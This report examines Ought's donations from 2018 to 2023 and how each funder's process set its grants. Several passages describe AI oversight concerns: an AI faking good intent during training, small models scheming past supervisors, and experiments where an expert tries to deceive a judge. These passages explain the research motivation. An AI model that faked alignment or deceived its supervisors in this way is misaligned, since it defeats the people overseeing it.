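# Ought's funding from Open Philanthropy and other donors

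## What Ought was and who paid for it

Ought was a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that studied how people could hand complex reasoning to machine learning systems and still check the result. Its best-known product is Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find academic papers and extract information from them. From 2018 to 2023 Ought relied mainly on donations, largely from people and foundations interested in the long-term risks of AI. In September 2023 it announced the sale of Elicit to a new company.

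Funders and Ought published awards totaling about $10.27 million over those years. Nearly half of that was a single $5 million grant from the FTX Future Fund in 2022. About 59% of the remaining roughly $5.27 million came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures.

### From experiments with people to a product

Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, came from cognitive science. According to Ought, he earned his doctorate at MIT, co-created a programming language for probabilistic machine learning, and then worked as a postdoctoral researcher in Noah Goodman's lab at Stanford. Cause IQ's *Ought*, a profile that draws on tax filings, gives 2016 as the year Ought was formed, though Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* still described it as a "new organization" in May 2018. Ought was a 501(c)(3), the US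 tax category for charities. Jungwon Byun, previously head of growth at the lending company Upstart, was its cofounder and chief operating officer. The early board consisted of Stuhlmüller, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, and Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI researching alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Christiano also gave Ought money, and he was a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy when it made its first grant to Ought.

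In an early statement, Ought said its mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". It had in mind questions whose answers can't be checked quickly. Ought (2020) gave examples such as whether to save for retirement or pay off a student loan, and how to plan hiring for the next few years. It worried that developers would train AI on fast, plentiful signals, like retweets and video views, and end up with answers that only look good.

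At first, people did most of the reasoning in Ought's experiments. In early 2020 the lab was still working in small settings, mostly with human experts. Ought said in a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022 that choosing a task for the early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the mechanism to test. The staff had to decide whether participants should reason about essays, exam questions, movie reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they found it hard to tell whether the idea was wrong or the task was a poor test of it.

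Ought also worked on forecasting and built Ergo, an open-source library for combining human judgment with models. From this work, the staff concluded that forecasts on many questions were limited more by the research and reasoning behind them than by the forecasting software, and they decided to concentrate on research and reasoning. By August 2022 the lab had ten people and called itself "product-driven". More than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, and roughly 10,000 were using it each month.

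The company that took over Elicit is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter along with profit. Most of Ought's staff had already moved there when Ought (2023) announced the sale. Ought held an equity stake in the new company and expected to do very little itself for the next few years. According to the same announcement, Elicit had raised $9 million. That money went to the company, so it does not count as donations to Ought.

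### Factored cognition and process supervision

The research idea that runs through all of this is factored cognition: split a hard question into small sub-questions that separate people or models can answer and others can check. Ought's own example in 2022 was the question of whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. Slightly reworded, the breakdown goes like this:

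- Were the participants unaware of which treatment they got?
  - Did the study use a placebo?
    - Which passages of the paper mention one?
      - Does this particular passage report a placebo?
  - Could participants tell which group they were in?
- Were the researchers unaware too?

At the lowest level, a model gets one paragraph and one question. It returns a confidence level and marks the phrases that bear on the answer, which a person can check in a few seconds. These answers are then used to answer the questions above them. For example, if a passage reports a placebo, the study had one. If the study had a placebo and participants could not tell which group they were in, the participants were blind. If the researchers were also blind, the study was double-blind. Anyone who doubts the final answer can go down the tree and find any step that went wrong.

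For a single paper this is a convenience, since a careful reader could settle the matter alone. AI safety funders cared about it because of harder cases, such as an AI system producing a long policy analysis or research plan that no human expert can assess as a whole. A supervisor who sees only the finished product may approve something that merely looks right. If the system works in small steps that people or other models can check, supervision might still be possible. In 2020 Ought described the need for systems that help people "evaluate work that is too complex for us to evaluate directly".

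Process supervision means judging an AI system by the steps of its reasoning, not only by its final output. In end-to-end training, by contrast, developers adjust a whole system at once until its outputs score well, usually with human raters. Ought objected that such a score cannot distinguish a system with the right intent from one that fakes it during training. It proposed building a large system out of smaller models, each with a job that people understand, and not optimizing all the parts jointly for the final result.

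One participant in the 2022 session objected, asking whether the small models could themselves be misaligned, and whether a collection of them could become so effective that it carried out a task in a way nobody wanted. Ought replied that such failures were less likely because a smaller model has less room for scheming that its supervisors would miss, and a well-specified task makes it easier to collect feedback and probe for failures. Ought granted that it would probably not eliminate end-to-end training, but argued that reducing it would still help. It also rejected an easier defense, that Elicit only gives advice and takes no actions, because it saw little difference between advising and acting for a very capable system.

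This fairly modest case depends on how much difficult work can be broken into checkable pieces. Ought treated that as an open question. Its staff said they sometimes worried about applying decomposition where it did not fit, and that part of the research was finding out where it is useful or competitive.

### What counts as an award

Open Philanthropy's three grants were general support, meaning that Ought could spend the money on any part of its work. So were the awards that came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and for other donors. In 2018, Open Philanthropy noted that Ought intended to hire up to four more employees, but this plan wasn't a condition of the grant, and Ought could switch from experiments to a product without asking the funder's permission. The FTX money was different, at least on paper, because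 the Future Fund (2022) described the $5 million in a progress report as being for Ought's work building Elicit.

A published award can also differ from the cash received. Open Philanthropy says it "recommended" its grants, because it advised on them and a separate body paid. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2018)* therefore lists the same $525,000 again, as a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy also spread payment of the 2019 grant of $1,000,000 over two years.

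A recommendation usually leads to a payment, but not always. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) round, which gave Ought $50,000, the Centre for Effective Altruism did not approve two grants to other people, of $20,000 and $28,000, that the fund's managers had recommended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) warned that some of the listed grants might fall through if they proved too difficult or slow to finalize. The same warning appears in the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), which lists Tallinn's later $542,000, and in its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), which lists the last award to Ought, $358,000.

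The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki page *Ought* gives $60,000 as the total from Effective Altruism Funds, the platform that hosts the Long-Term Future Fund. Subtracting the $50,000 from April 2019 leaves $10,000 for 2018, the smallest grant. Longterm Wiki's *Aiming to implement AI alignment concepts in real-world applications* lists a grant of that size in October 2018.

### The published awards

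| Date | Funder | Amount | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | Paul Christiano | no published amount | Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | Long-Term Future Fund | $10,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | Long-Term Future Fund |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Late 2019 round | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $100,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
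| Late 2019 round | Jaan Tallinn | $150,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 | Open Philanthropy |
| Announced February 2020 | Paul Christiano | $900,000 | Ought |
| Announced February 2020 | Small donors | $40,559 | Ought |
| Second half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $542,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $5,000,000 | Future Fund |
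| First half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn or the Future of Life Institute | $358,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| **Total** | | **$10,268,892** | |
| **Total without FTX** | | **$5,268,892** | |

There is a second total because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders funded the Future Fund, went bankrupt in November 2022. Of all the entries, the Future Fund award is the most likely to differ from the amount Ought could safely spend.

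In February 2020 Ought announced that it had raised "$3.8 million", most of which is already in the funders' own figures. The total includes $2,593,333 from Open Philanthropy, which is the sum of its November 2019 and January 2020 grants, and $250,000 from Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Only Christiano's $900,000 and the $40,559 from small donors are not in those figures. Adding the announced total to the funders' figures would therefore count about $2.84 million twice. The announcement also names Effective Giving and the donor Ben Delo, whose $260,000 contribution is already included in the Open Philanthropy figure.

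It is unclear who paid the 2023 award. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, were both funders in that round, and the announcement did not state which of them would pay Ought. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) lists $358,000 as the institute's own grant, labeled "amount recommended". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's combined list of past rounds credits the same sum to Tallinn. Two separate grants are very unlikely because the amount and round are the same, so this report counts the award once. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names both funders in other entries where they split a grant, which is some evidence against a split here.

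Totals on other sites can be lower. As of July 2022, the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on Ought listed $5 million from the Future Fund, over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the $60,000 already mentioned, for a total of just under $9 million. Those figures match the funders' own, except that the entry attributes Tallinn's personal money to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The entry also omits Christiano and the small donors, who together gave more than $940,000.

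Even $10.27 million is a lower bound on what donors awarded. Open Philanthropy said in 2018 that Christiano would also make a grant alongside its first one, but did not give the amount of his. The $900,000 probably does not include his grant, since Ought described those gifts as new donations when it announced them in 2020. In 2022 Ought was also experimenting with collecting donations from researchers who used Elicit, but it did not say how much it raised.

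Tax filings give a rough check on the scale of Ought's funding, but they can't be matched line by line with the awards. Cause IQ shows revenue of $5,063,386 and expenses of $3,124,620 for 2023, a year in which the only published award is the $358,000 one. ProPublica's *Ought Inc* lists revenue of $2.16 million and expenses of $2.41 million for 2024, after the last published award. A charity's accounting year need not follow the calendar, and its revenue can include sales and investment income as well as gifts. Under accrual accounting, it can also include gifts promised but not yet paid.

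## Open Philanthropy's three grants, 2018 to 2020

Open Philanthropy recommended $3,118,333 for Ought over 20 months, in three grants that grew from $525,000 to $1,593,333. It explained its reasons in any detail only for the first and smallest grant. The 2019 writeup is three sentences long, and the 2020 one refers to earlier writeups for its reasons.

### The 2018 case

Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, investigated the first grant. Someone else wrote the public page about it, which Dewey and Ought's staff reviewed. The grant funded research on "deliberation and amplification". Deliberation is the thinking that goes into a decision. Amplification means making a person or model more capable by letting them hand parts of a problem to many helpers. Ought wanted to organize the work of people and algorithms so that the combined system would stay aligned with human interests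 even as the algorithms took on a much larger role.

Ought planned to start with conceptual research and prototypes, then move toward experiments and applications if early results supported that. Stuhlmüller thought people would eventually use AI to deliberate and make wise decisions. He wanted a concrete picture of how that might work, partly so that others could criticize and improve it.

Open Philanthropy gave four reasons for the grant:

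1. It considered this kind of research important and neglected.
2. Christiano was excited about Ought's plan and work, and Open Philanthropy trusted his judgment.
3. The plan looked flexible, and Stuhlmüller seemed ready to notice problems and adjust.
4. There were "minor indications" that Ought was well run. It had an affiliation with Noah Goodman at Stanford and a place in the Stanford-StartX accelerator, and Stuhlmüller had already done some research, prototyping, testing and public speaking.

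The budget was for staff, and Ought expected to hire a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher by 2020. The budget section of Open Philanthropy's page lists "up to four" hires, but the opening paragraph lists "up to three", funded by Open Philanthropy and a separate grant from Christiano. Open Philanthropy did not reconcile the two numbers. It also referred to maintaining "a four-person team", which would fit Stuhlmüller plus three hires. It expected the combined funding to last one to three years, depending on how quickly Ought hired.

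Ought planned to post its results and code online, and to publish academic papers only when the extra effort was clearly justified. Open Philanthropy did not expect many papers and would treat any as a bonus. This was reasonable for a small lab building prototypes, but it meant that peer reviewers would rarely check the work, so Open Philanthropy had to rely more on its own advisers.

Dewey and another technical advisor were to call Stuhlmüller once a year and review anything Ought had published. They would ask about hiring, research, implementation, testing, interest from other researchers, and significant changes of plan. Open Philanthropy would consider giving more money if Ought wanted to hire more people while keeping reasonable reserves, or to extend its funding after two to two and a half years with a team of four. In either case Dewey expected to "lean strongly toward renewal or increased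 support", provided the research progress looked impressive to Open Philanthropy and its technical advisors. Other measures of success mattered less, though the page does not define impressive progress.

### How much rested on Christiano

Christiano influenced more of the case than the second reason. Open Philanthropy referred readers to a post of his to explain deliberation and amplification, and as a technical advisor he could also have a say in renewal. The rest of the case consists of a view about which research is neglected, a good impression of the founder, and signs of competence that Open Philanthropy itself called minor.

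When Open Philanthropy awarded the grant in May 2018, there was hardly any evidence that factored cognition works. Two months later, Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) reported that the lab had not yet done serious experiments on the idea. Single users had tried it informally in Mosaic, Ought's web app for breaking questions down. The staff thought they should already have run basic experiments with several users, and planned some with about five participants over the following two months.

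However, a new organization has little record to judge, so a funder that insists on results will mostly support established labs. If the research was as neglected as Open Philanthropy believed, few people could have assessed the plan, and Christiano knew the subject well. He also put in his own money, which is some reason to think his enthusiasm was sincere. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its opening paragraph that he was both an adviser and a funder, so readers could discount his endorsement. It did not mention his seat on Ought's board, which he may have taken later.

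This is a decent defense of a first grant of $525,000. Still, Christiano's advice and his donation presumably came from the same belief about Ought, so they count as one endorsement. Open Philanthropy cited no other expert's opinion of the plan, and disclosure doesn't make up for that. The defense is weaker for the later grants, because by then Ought had a record.

### The 2019 renewal

In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,000,000 over two years, again with Dewey as investigator. The writeup notes the earlier grant and describes Ought's research as relevant to AI alignment, but it includes no budget, no case for the grant, and no answers to the 2018 questions. (It calls the research "factored condition", evidently a slip for "factored cognition".) Only 18 months had passed since the first grant, so Ought's wish to hire seems the more likely reason for the renewal, but Open Philanthropy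 did not say so.

Ought was more forthcoming. Its staff published a long update, Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), in October, about a month before the renewal. Together with Ought's short summary of it, the update answers most of what Open Philanthropy had planned to ask:

| Open Philanthropy's 2018 question | Ought's position in October 2019 |
|---|---|
| Hiring | A machine learning researcher and a chief operating officer had joined; Ought was still looking for an engineering lead |
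| Research | Ought had not yet shown that its main method worked reliably |
| Implementation | Mosaic was in use, and a more flexible replacement was in development |
| Testing | More than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week in total |
| Interest from other researchers | Ten academics had agreed to review experiments; Ought reported no outside team building on its results |
| Changes of plan | In March 2019 Ought had switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers |

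Ought called its new method factored evaluation. In a typical experiment, a judge had to work out what a critic at the music site Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of text. Two experts who could read the whole review proposed different answers, one honest and one meant to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing, and each question started a new round in which a different judge picked between two expert answers. The experts could argue however they liked but could not misquote the review.

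The method required judges to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a skilled deceiver, and Ought had not shown that they could. The trees of questions also grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies suited only this game, so the staff decided to design strategies themselves.

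Ought had also tried to automate the splitting with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One system broke questions into parts, searched Google and combined the answers. It got about 30% of a set of complex questions right. The staff called this and a related result "initial (weak) evidence" that the approach was promising.

By February 2020, Ought had published another experiment, in which each participant saw one step of an argument about a movie review and judged whether that step was valid. The method caught some bad arguments, but participants disagreed about individual steps so often that Ought called the method "brittle", even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, at first as a tool for forecasters.

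It's hard to say whether this was the impressive progress that Dewey had asked for. Ought was candid about failures and quick to change its methods, which supports the third reason for the 2018 grant. But after 18 months it still couldn't show that its central idea worked. Ought described its donors as taking a "hits-based" approach, which means accepting that many grants will fail for the sake of a few large successes. Such a funder could renew a grant despite inconclusive results, especially if it thought the question was worth paying to answer. Open Philanthropy may have reasoned this way, but it didn't publish its reasoning.

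### How a committee set the 2020 amount

The next and largest grant came two months later, in January 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator instead of Dewey. Open Philanthropy had set up this committee to decide grant sizes for some of its largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

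Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the committee's members as staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organizations. They read material the grantees had submitted and met to discuss it and how much more money each grantee could use well. Each member then voted on how to divide a set budget among several grantees, and could vote to save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the grant amounts.

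For example, if three members voted to give an organization $1 million, $1.5 million and $2.3 million, it would get the average, $1.6 million. Each member's votes, including any savings, add up to the same budget, so the averages do too. Averaging also gives every member some influence on every grant. On a committee of five, a member who raises a vote by $500,000 raises the grant by $100,000, even if the other four disagree. Under majority rule, that member could have no effect. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgment.

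Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because it had struggled to decide how large these grants should be and to understand each grantee well enough to provide what it considered sufficient oversight. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organizations. That warning dates from September 2019 or earlier and concerns the committee's grantees in general, but it is still a reason not to treat the $1,593,333 as the result of a close audit of Ought.

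Open Philanthropy did not name the members on the committee's page, so readers cannot tell whether Christiano was one of them. The Ought writeup did not include the individual votes either, so an average near $1.6 million could have come from members who all agreed, or from a few who wanted to give far more and others who wanted to give nothing. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022 and moved its work to two grantmaking teams.

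Open Philanthropy wrote only one thing about the merits of the grant, that it saw the "basic pros and cons" much as it had in past writeups. The 2018 page includes a case for Ought but no section on risks or reservations, and the 2019 page has neither pros nor cons. Open Philanthropy used the same sentence about pros and cons in its 2020 writeup for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another AI safety nonprofit. The sentence seems to have been standard text for committee grants, and we can learn little from it about how anyone viewed Ought's results.

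### The $260,000 that Ben Delo did not pay

Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2019)* and Open Philanthropy both list the 2019 grant at $1,000,000. For the 2020 grant, Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists $1,333,333, $260,000 less than Open Philanthropy's $1,593,333.

The difference is the share that Ought credited to Effective Giving and Ben Delo, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Effective Giving, later renamed Longview Philanthropy, advised Delo on his donations. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, had announced its funding partnership with Delo in November 2019. Delo was to provide around $5 million a year at first, and Open Philanthropy would decide where it went.

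In an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) explained that Open Philanthropy had dropped the plan after legal charges against Delo and had never received any funding from him. It had already told a few grantees that the partnership was paying for part of their grants, but all of that money came from Open Philanthropy's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Ought's credit to Delo therefore accurately described the plan in early 2020, but he did not pay the $260,000.

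The same thing happened with a 2020 grant to MIRI. MIRI announced $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy and attributed $1.46 million of it to the Delo partnership. It later added a note that other funders had provided that $1.46 million and that the grant's size had not changed. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750, which is lower by exactly the planned Delo share. Most likely, Good Ventures listed only its own planned part of each grant and did not revise the entries when the partnership fell through.

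This makes $1,593,333 the better figure for Ought's 2020 grant. It is less clear which legal entity paid the last $260,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, donor-advised funds and other affiliated bodies also pay some grants, so it may not have been Good Ventures.

Delo separately donated to Ought on Longview's advice. Ought thanked him in October 2019, before Open Philanthropy announced the partnership. Ought did not publish the amount, so the totals of published awards exclude this gift.

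### Assessments after the fact

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an assessment of Ought's results against its 2018 questions, though it may well have made one internally as a result of the annual calls.

The main outside attempt to value any of these grants covers only the first. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to compare how much difference nine grants had made, using what people had learned since 2018. A grant's effect is not the same as the value of the project it funds. If Ought could easily have raised the $525,000 elsewhere, the grant would be worth little even if the research was excellent.

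Participants first estimated the grants' value in two ways. In one, they compared pairs of grants, giving a range for how many times as valuable one was as the other, such as "1 to 10", and an app turned the answers into a scale. In the other, they sorted the grants into groups, compared each with a reference grant, and compared the reference grants with one year of Christiano's work. They then made a best guess, discussed the grants for about an hour, and divided roughly 100 points of value among all nine.

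The two initial methods often gave contradictory results. For Ought's $525,000 grant, three of the five researchers gave 90% ranges that did not overlap between the two methods. In early comparisons, one participant judged a grant for AI governance research at Oxford to be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as Ought's, and Ought's to be 1 to 10 times as valuable as a much larger grant to UC Berkeley.

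After the discussion, the estimates mostly agreed. Many researchers assigned most of the total value to a single grant, and there was wide agreement that several others were close to worthless. Sempere treated the agreement as only weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure could also have produced it. He had picked friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted, and his briefing to them included some of his own opinions. The exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, or about three to five hours per grant, and he recommended slower methods for important decisions. The exercise is too rough to settle whether the first grant was a good use of money, and it has no bearing on the other $2.6 million.

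Open Philanthropy's last published grant to Ought was the January 2020 award. There is no sign of a later grant to Ought, or of any grant to Elicit, under the name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. There is also no public explanation of why the grants stopped.

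## Grants from panels and individual donors

Donors other than Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund accounted for about $2.15 million of the published awards to Ought. Panels of evaluators recommended $1.21 million of that, and nearly all the rest came from Christiano.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's two grants

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, and a small team of managers decides which projects to fund. It first gave Ought $10,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) gives a payout date of November 30, a month later than the date on Longterm Wiki. The managers called Ought's approach "interesting and worth trying" and thought the team was strong. They kept the grant small because they understood that Ought was limited more by hiring than by funding. They also wanted to show what type of organization they were likely to fund in future.

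The fund had about $120,000 available and granted only $95,500, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the size of Ought's grant. The fund didn't grant the rest because a rushed application process had left it too little time to evaluate some promising applicants. MIRI received $40,000 in the same round.

Ought's tax filings are consistent with the managers' view of hiring. Ought received $809,500 in contributions and spent $546,024 in the fiscal year that ended in February 2019, according to ProPublica.

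The fund's second grant to Ought, in spring 2019, was for $50,000. The fund had taken applications for about a month when it unexpectedly received a donation of about $715,000, so it reopened applications for another two weeks. The managers voted independently and discussed the applications to reach a consensus. Matt Wage, who wrote the entry on Ought, said the reasoning was largely the same as before and reprinted the 2018 text, including the remark about making only a small grant. He added that Ought was getting almost all its funding from two sources and was trying to change that, which the managers wanted to help it do.

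Wage did not name the two sources, but they were probably Open Philanthropy and Christiano. Open Philanthropy's $525,000 was about 65% of Ought's contributions in the year to February 2019. Apart from that and the fund's own $10,000, Ought received $274,500. Christiano's 2018 grant was therefore at most roughly that amount, assuming Ought recorded all these gifts in the same year.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant to Ought grew fivefold from 2018 to 2019, but this may not reflect growing confidence in Ought. The 2019 round, at $875,150, was about nine times as large as the 2018 one, and Ought's share fell from 10% to 6%. Wage did not mention any results from the first grant, whereas another manager, Oliver Habryka, reported in the same post good testimonials for an event that the fund had supported in 2018. The entry on Ought may be short only because Wage was busy, since the fund said the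 length of each writeup depended on how much time its managers had.

### How the S-Process sets a grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process (the S stands for "simulation") works very differently from a committee vote. In each of the three rounds that gave money to Ought, six evaluators, called recommenders, advised one or more funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund described the steps most clearly in its 2023 announcement:

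1. Each recommender states how much value a further dollar would have for each applicant. This usually depends on how much the applicant already has. A lab might badly need its first $100,000 and have little use for a second.
2. The funders rate the recommenders in a similar way, by stating how much value they see in deferring to each one. This determines how much influence each recommender has over the money.
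3. An algorithm goes through the recommenders in turn and allocates some money on behalf of each, giving priority to the applicants that the recommender values most at that point.
4. The recommenders discuss their evaluations, choosing topics by approval voting, and revise their numbers. They then run the simulation again, and their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting.
5. The funders can make final adjustments to the amounts.

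The funders can also use what they have learned from the process to make grants it did not endorse. In 2019 each recommender could veto a grant's official endorsement, which kept the grant off the published list, but a funder could still pay it. The 2021 announcement does not mention a veto. By 2023 recommenders could instead publicly disendorse a grant, and the fund would mark it as controversial, though none did so in that round.

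An invented example shows how much the method matters. Suppose two recommenders, A and B, each direct $150,000, and they give these values per dollar to Ought and to a rival applicant:

| | Ought's first $100,000 | Further dollars to Ought | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Recommender B | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A gives Ought $100,000. After that, another dollar to Ought is worth only 2 to A, so A gives the remaining $50,000 to the rival. B gives the rival all $150,000. Ought ends up with $100,000 and the rival with $200,000.

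If the panel averaged the scores instead, Ought's first $100,000 would score 4.5 and the rival would score 5, so the rival would get all $300,000. Open Philanthropy's committee averaged dollar amounts, which would give a result in between. A would vote to give Ought $100,000 of the $300,000 and B would vote to give it nothing, for an average of $50,000.

Now suppose that B also values Ought's first $100,000 at 8. Under the S-Process, the two recommenders would jointly give Ought that $100,000 and send the other $200,000 to the rival. Ought would receive the same amount as before, so the size of an award is weak evidence of how many recommenders liked the applicant.

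The Survival and Flourishing Fund intended this, and said in all three announcements that the system generally favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. An award to Ought is therefore good evidence that at least one recommender was excited about it, but not proof, because the funders made final adjustments. It is not evidence that the panel agreed. For the 2019 award, we also know that nobody used the veto.

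This seems a sensible way to fund unusual research, since averaging tends to favor applicants that nobody dislikes. But it also lets one person's mistake misdirect a lot of money, so that person's reasons matter. The fund did not publish reasons for its awards to Ought, and it let recommenders stay anonymous, so readers can't tell who strongly supported the grants.

### The awards of 2019, 2021 and 2023

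The totals below add up the grants listed in each announcement:

| Round | Award to Ought | Total of listed grants | Ought's share | Recommenders who agreed to be named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $250,000 | $2.0 million | 12% | Andrew Critch, Alex Flint, Oliver Habryka, Eric Rogstad, Alex Zhu |
| Second half of 2021 | $542,000 | $9.6 million | 6% | Beth Barnes, Oliver Habryka, Zvi Mowshowitz |
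| First half of 2023 | $358,000 | $20.5 million | 2% | Olle Häggström, Daniel Kokotajlo, Steve Omohundro |

The 2019 figure combines the awards from Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Only the Longevity Research Institute received more in that round, with $300,000. In 2021 two other funders took part, but neither gave to Ought.

Ought's share fell mainly because the rounds grew so much. The drop in dollars from 2021 to 2023 is harder to interpret without published reasons. The recommenders may have liked Ought less, or thought it needed less money after the FTX grant.

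### Who paid in 2023

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute disagree about who paid the 2023 award, but it was very likely the institute rather than Tallinn.

The best evidence comes from comparing the two organizations' figures for other grants in the round. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) includes seven grants that fit the round's announcement closely:

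| Recipient | Total in the round's announcement | Future of Life Institute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $358,000 | $358,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory | $380,000 | $380,000 |
| FAR AI | $2,028,000 | $1,858,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for work with a Berkeley AI center | $631,000 | $481,000 |
| Alignment Research Center's evaluations team | $3,247,000 | $1,401,000 |
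| Redwood Research | $1,098,000 | $500,000 |

The figures for FAR AI and the Berkeley initiative differ by $170,000 and $150,000. These differences equal the "speculation grants" that the two received before the round ended, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund counted toward their totals. For the Alignment Research Center and Redwood, the institute apparently paid part of the award and Tallinn the rest.

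The Survival and Flourishing Fund's combined list of past rounds credits Tallinn with the full amount of all these grants, including the $3,247,000 for the Alignment Research Center, so it conflicts with the institute's report on several grants besides Ought's. The fund's announcement of the next round has separate columns for the two funders. The combined list also separates them for that round, and its amounts for the institute match the institute's annual report to the dollar, including $162,000 for AI Impacts and $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Most likely, the institute's report is right and the combined list never recorded the split for the earlier round.

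The annual report calls its figures amounts "recommended", which leaves some doubt. But the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* lists the same grants, including Ought's, as awarded in 2023, with the status "Funds allocated".

The institute published the Ought grant on July 6, 2023, and described Ought as a lab that was building Elicit. Less than three months later, Ought announced the sale of Elicit. The grant was for general support, so Ought did not have to pass the money on with Elicit.

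### Christiano and the small donors

Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in funding in February 2020. Christiano's $900,000 was by far the largest gift from an individual, and 3.6 times what Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave together. Ought credited the small donations, about 1% of the total, to seven named donors "and others". One of the seven was the Calhoun/Christiano Family Fund at a community foundation in California. Ought did not say whether the fund was connected to Paul Christiano.

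Ought did not give Christiano's reasons either. He knew the lab unusually well, since its tax filings list him as an unpaid board member for every accounting year ending between February 2018 and February 2024. He was therefore already on the board in May 2018, when Open Philanthropy made its first grant partly because it trusted his judgment. His $900,000 gift suggests that someone with inside knowledge still believed in Ought after nearly two years of mixed results, though it doesn't show that Ought had persuaded anyone new.

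In the announcement, Ought thanked its donors for thinking about where society would be decades from now, which it said let it focus on what it thought was right in the long term. It also said the donors understood that it was an unusual mix of research lab and product developer, and were willing to discuss the details of the research and how to measure short-term progress.

A charity is unlikely to complain about its donors in an announcement thanking them, but the filings suggest that the donors' patience had practical value. At the end of February 2020 Ought had net assets of $3.84 million, more than three times what it spent in the previous year, though some of this may have been money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Ought could end one line of experiments and start building Elicit without first raising money for the new plan.

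It is unclear from the same figures how much difference each extra dollar made. Ought spent $1.18 million in the year to February 2020 and $1.17 million in the year after, so the new donations did not lead to a quick expansion. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 remark about hiring may still have been true. But a lab with several years of funding can make more credible job offers, and reserves gave Ought time to decide what kind of people it needed.

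### How diversified the money was

Excluding the FTX grant, and counting the 2023 award as the Future of Life Institute's, the published awards divide up like this:

| Source | Published awards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $3,118,333 | 59% |
| Paul Christiano | $900,000 | 17% |
| Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $792,000 | 15% |
| Future of Life Institute | $358,000 | 7% |
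| Long-Term Future Fund | $60,000 | 1% |
| Small donors | $40,559 | 1% |

Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund share a row because the fund's early money was originally his. The fund says it started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which Tallinn had funded. The two 2019 awards, though listed under separate names, therefore came from roughly one new source.

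By February 2020, nearly a year after the Long-Term Future Fund had tried to help Ought diversify its funding, Open Philanthropy and Christiano still accounted for 92% of the donations that Ought announced. In the next year with a published award, which ended in February 2022, Tallinn's $542,000 was equal to about 71% of Ought's contributions.

The Future of Life Institute brought in new money. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* reports revenue of $549.5 million for 2021, mostly from a gift by Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. But the institute chose Ought through the same panel that was advising Tallinn, and ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists Tallinn as an unpaid director of the institute.

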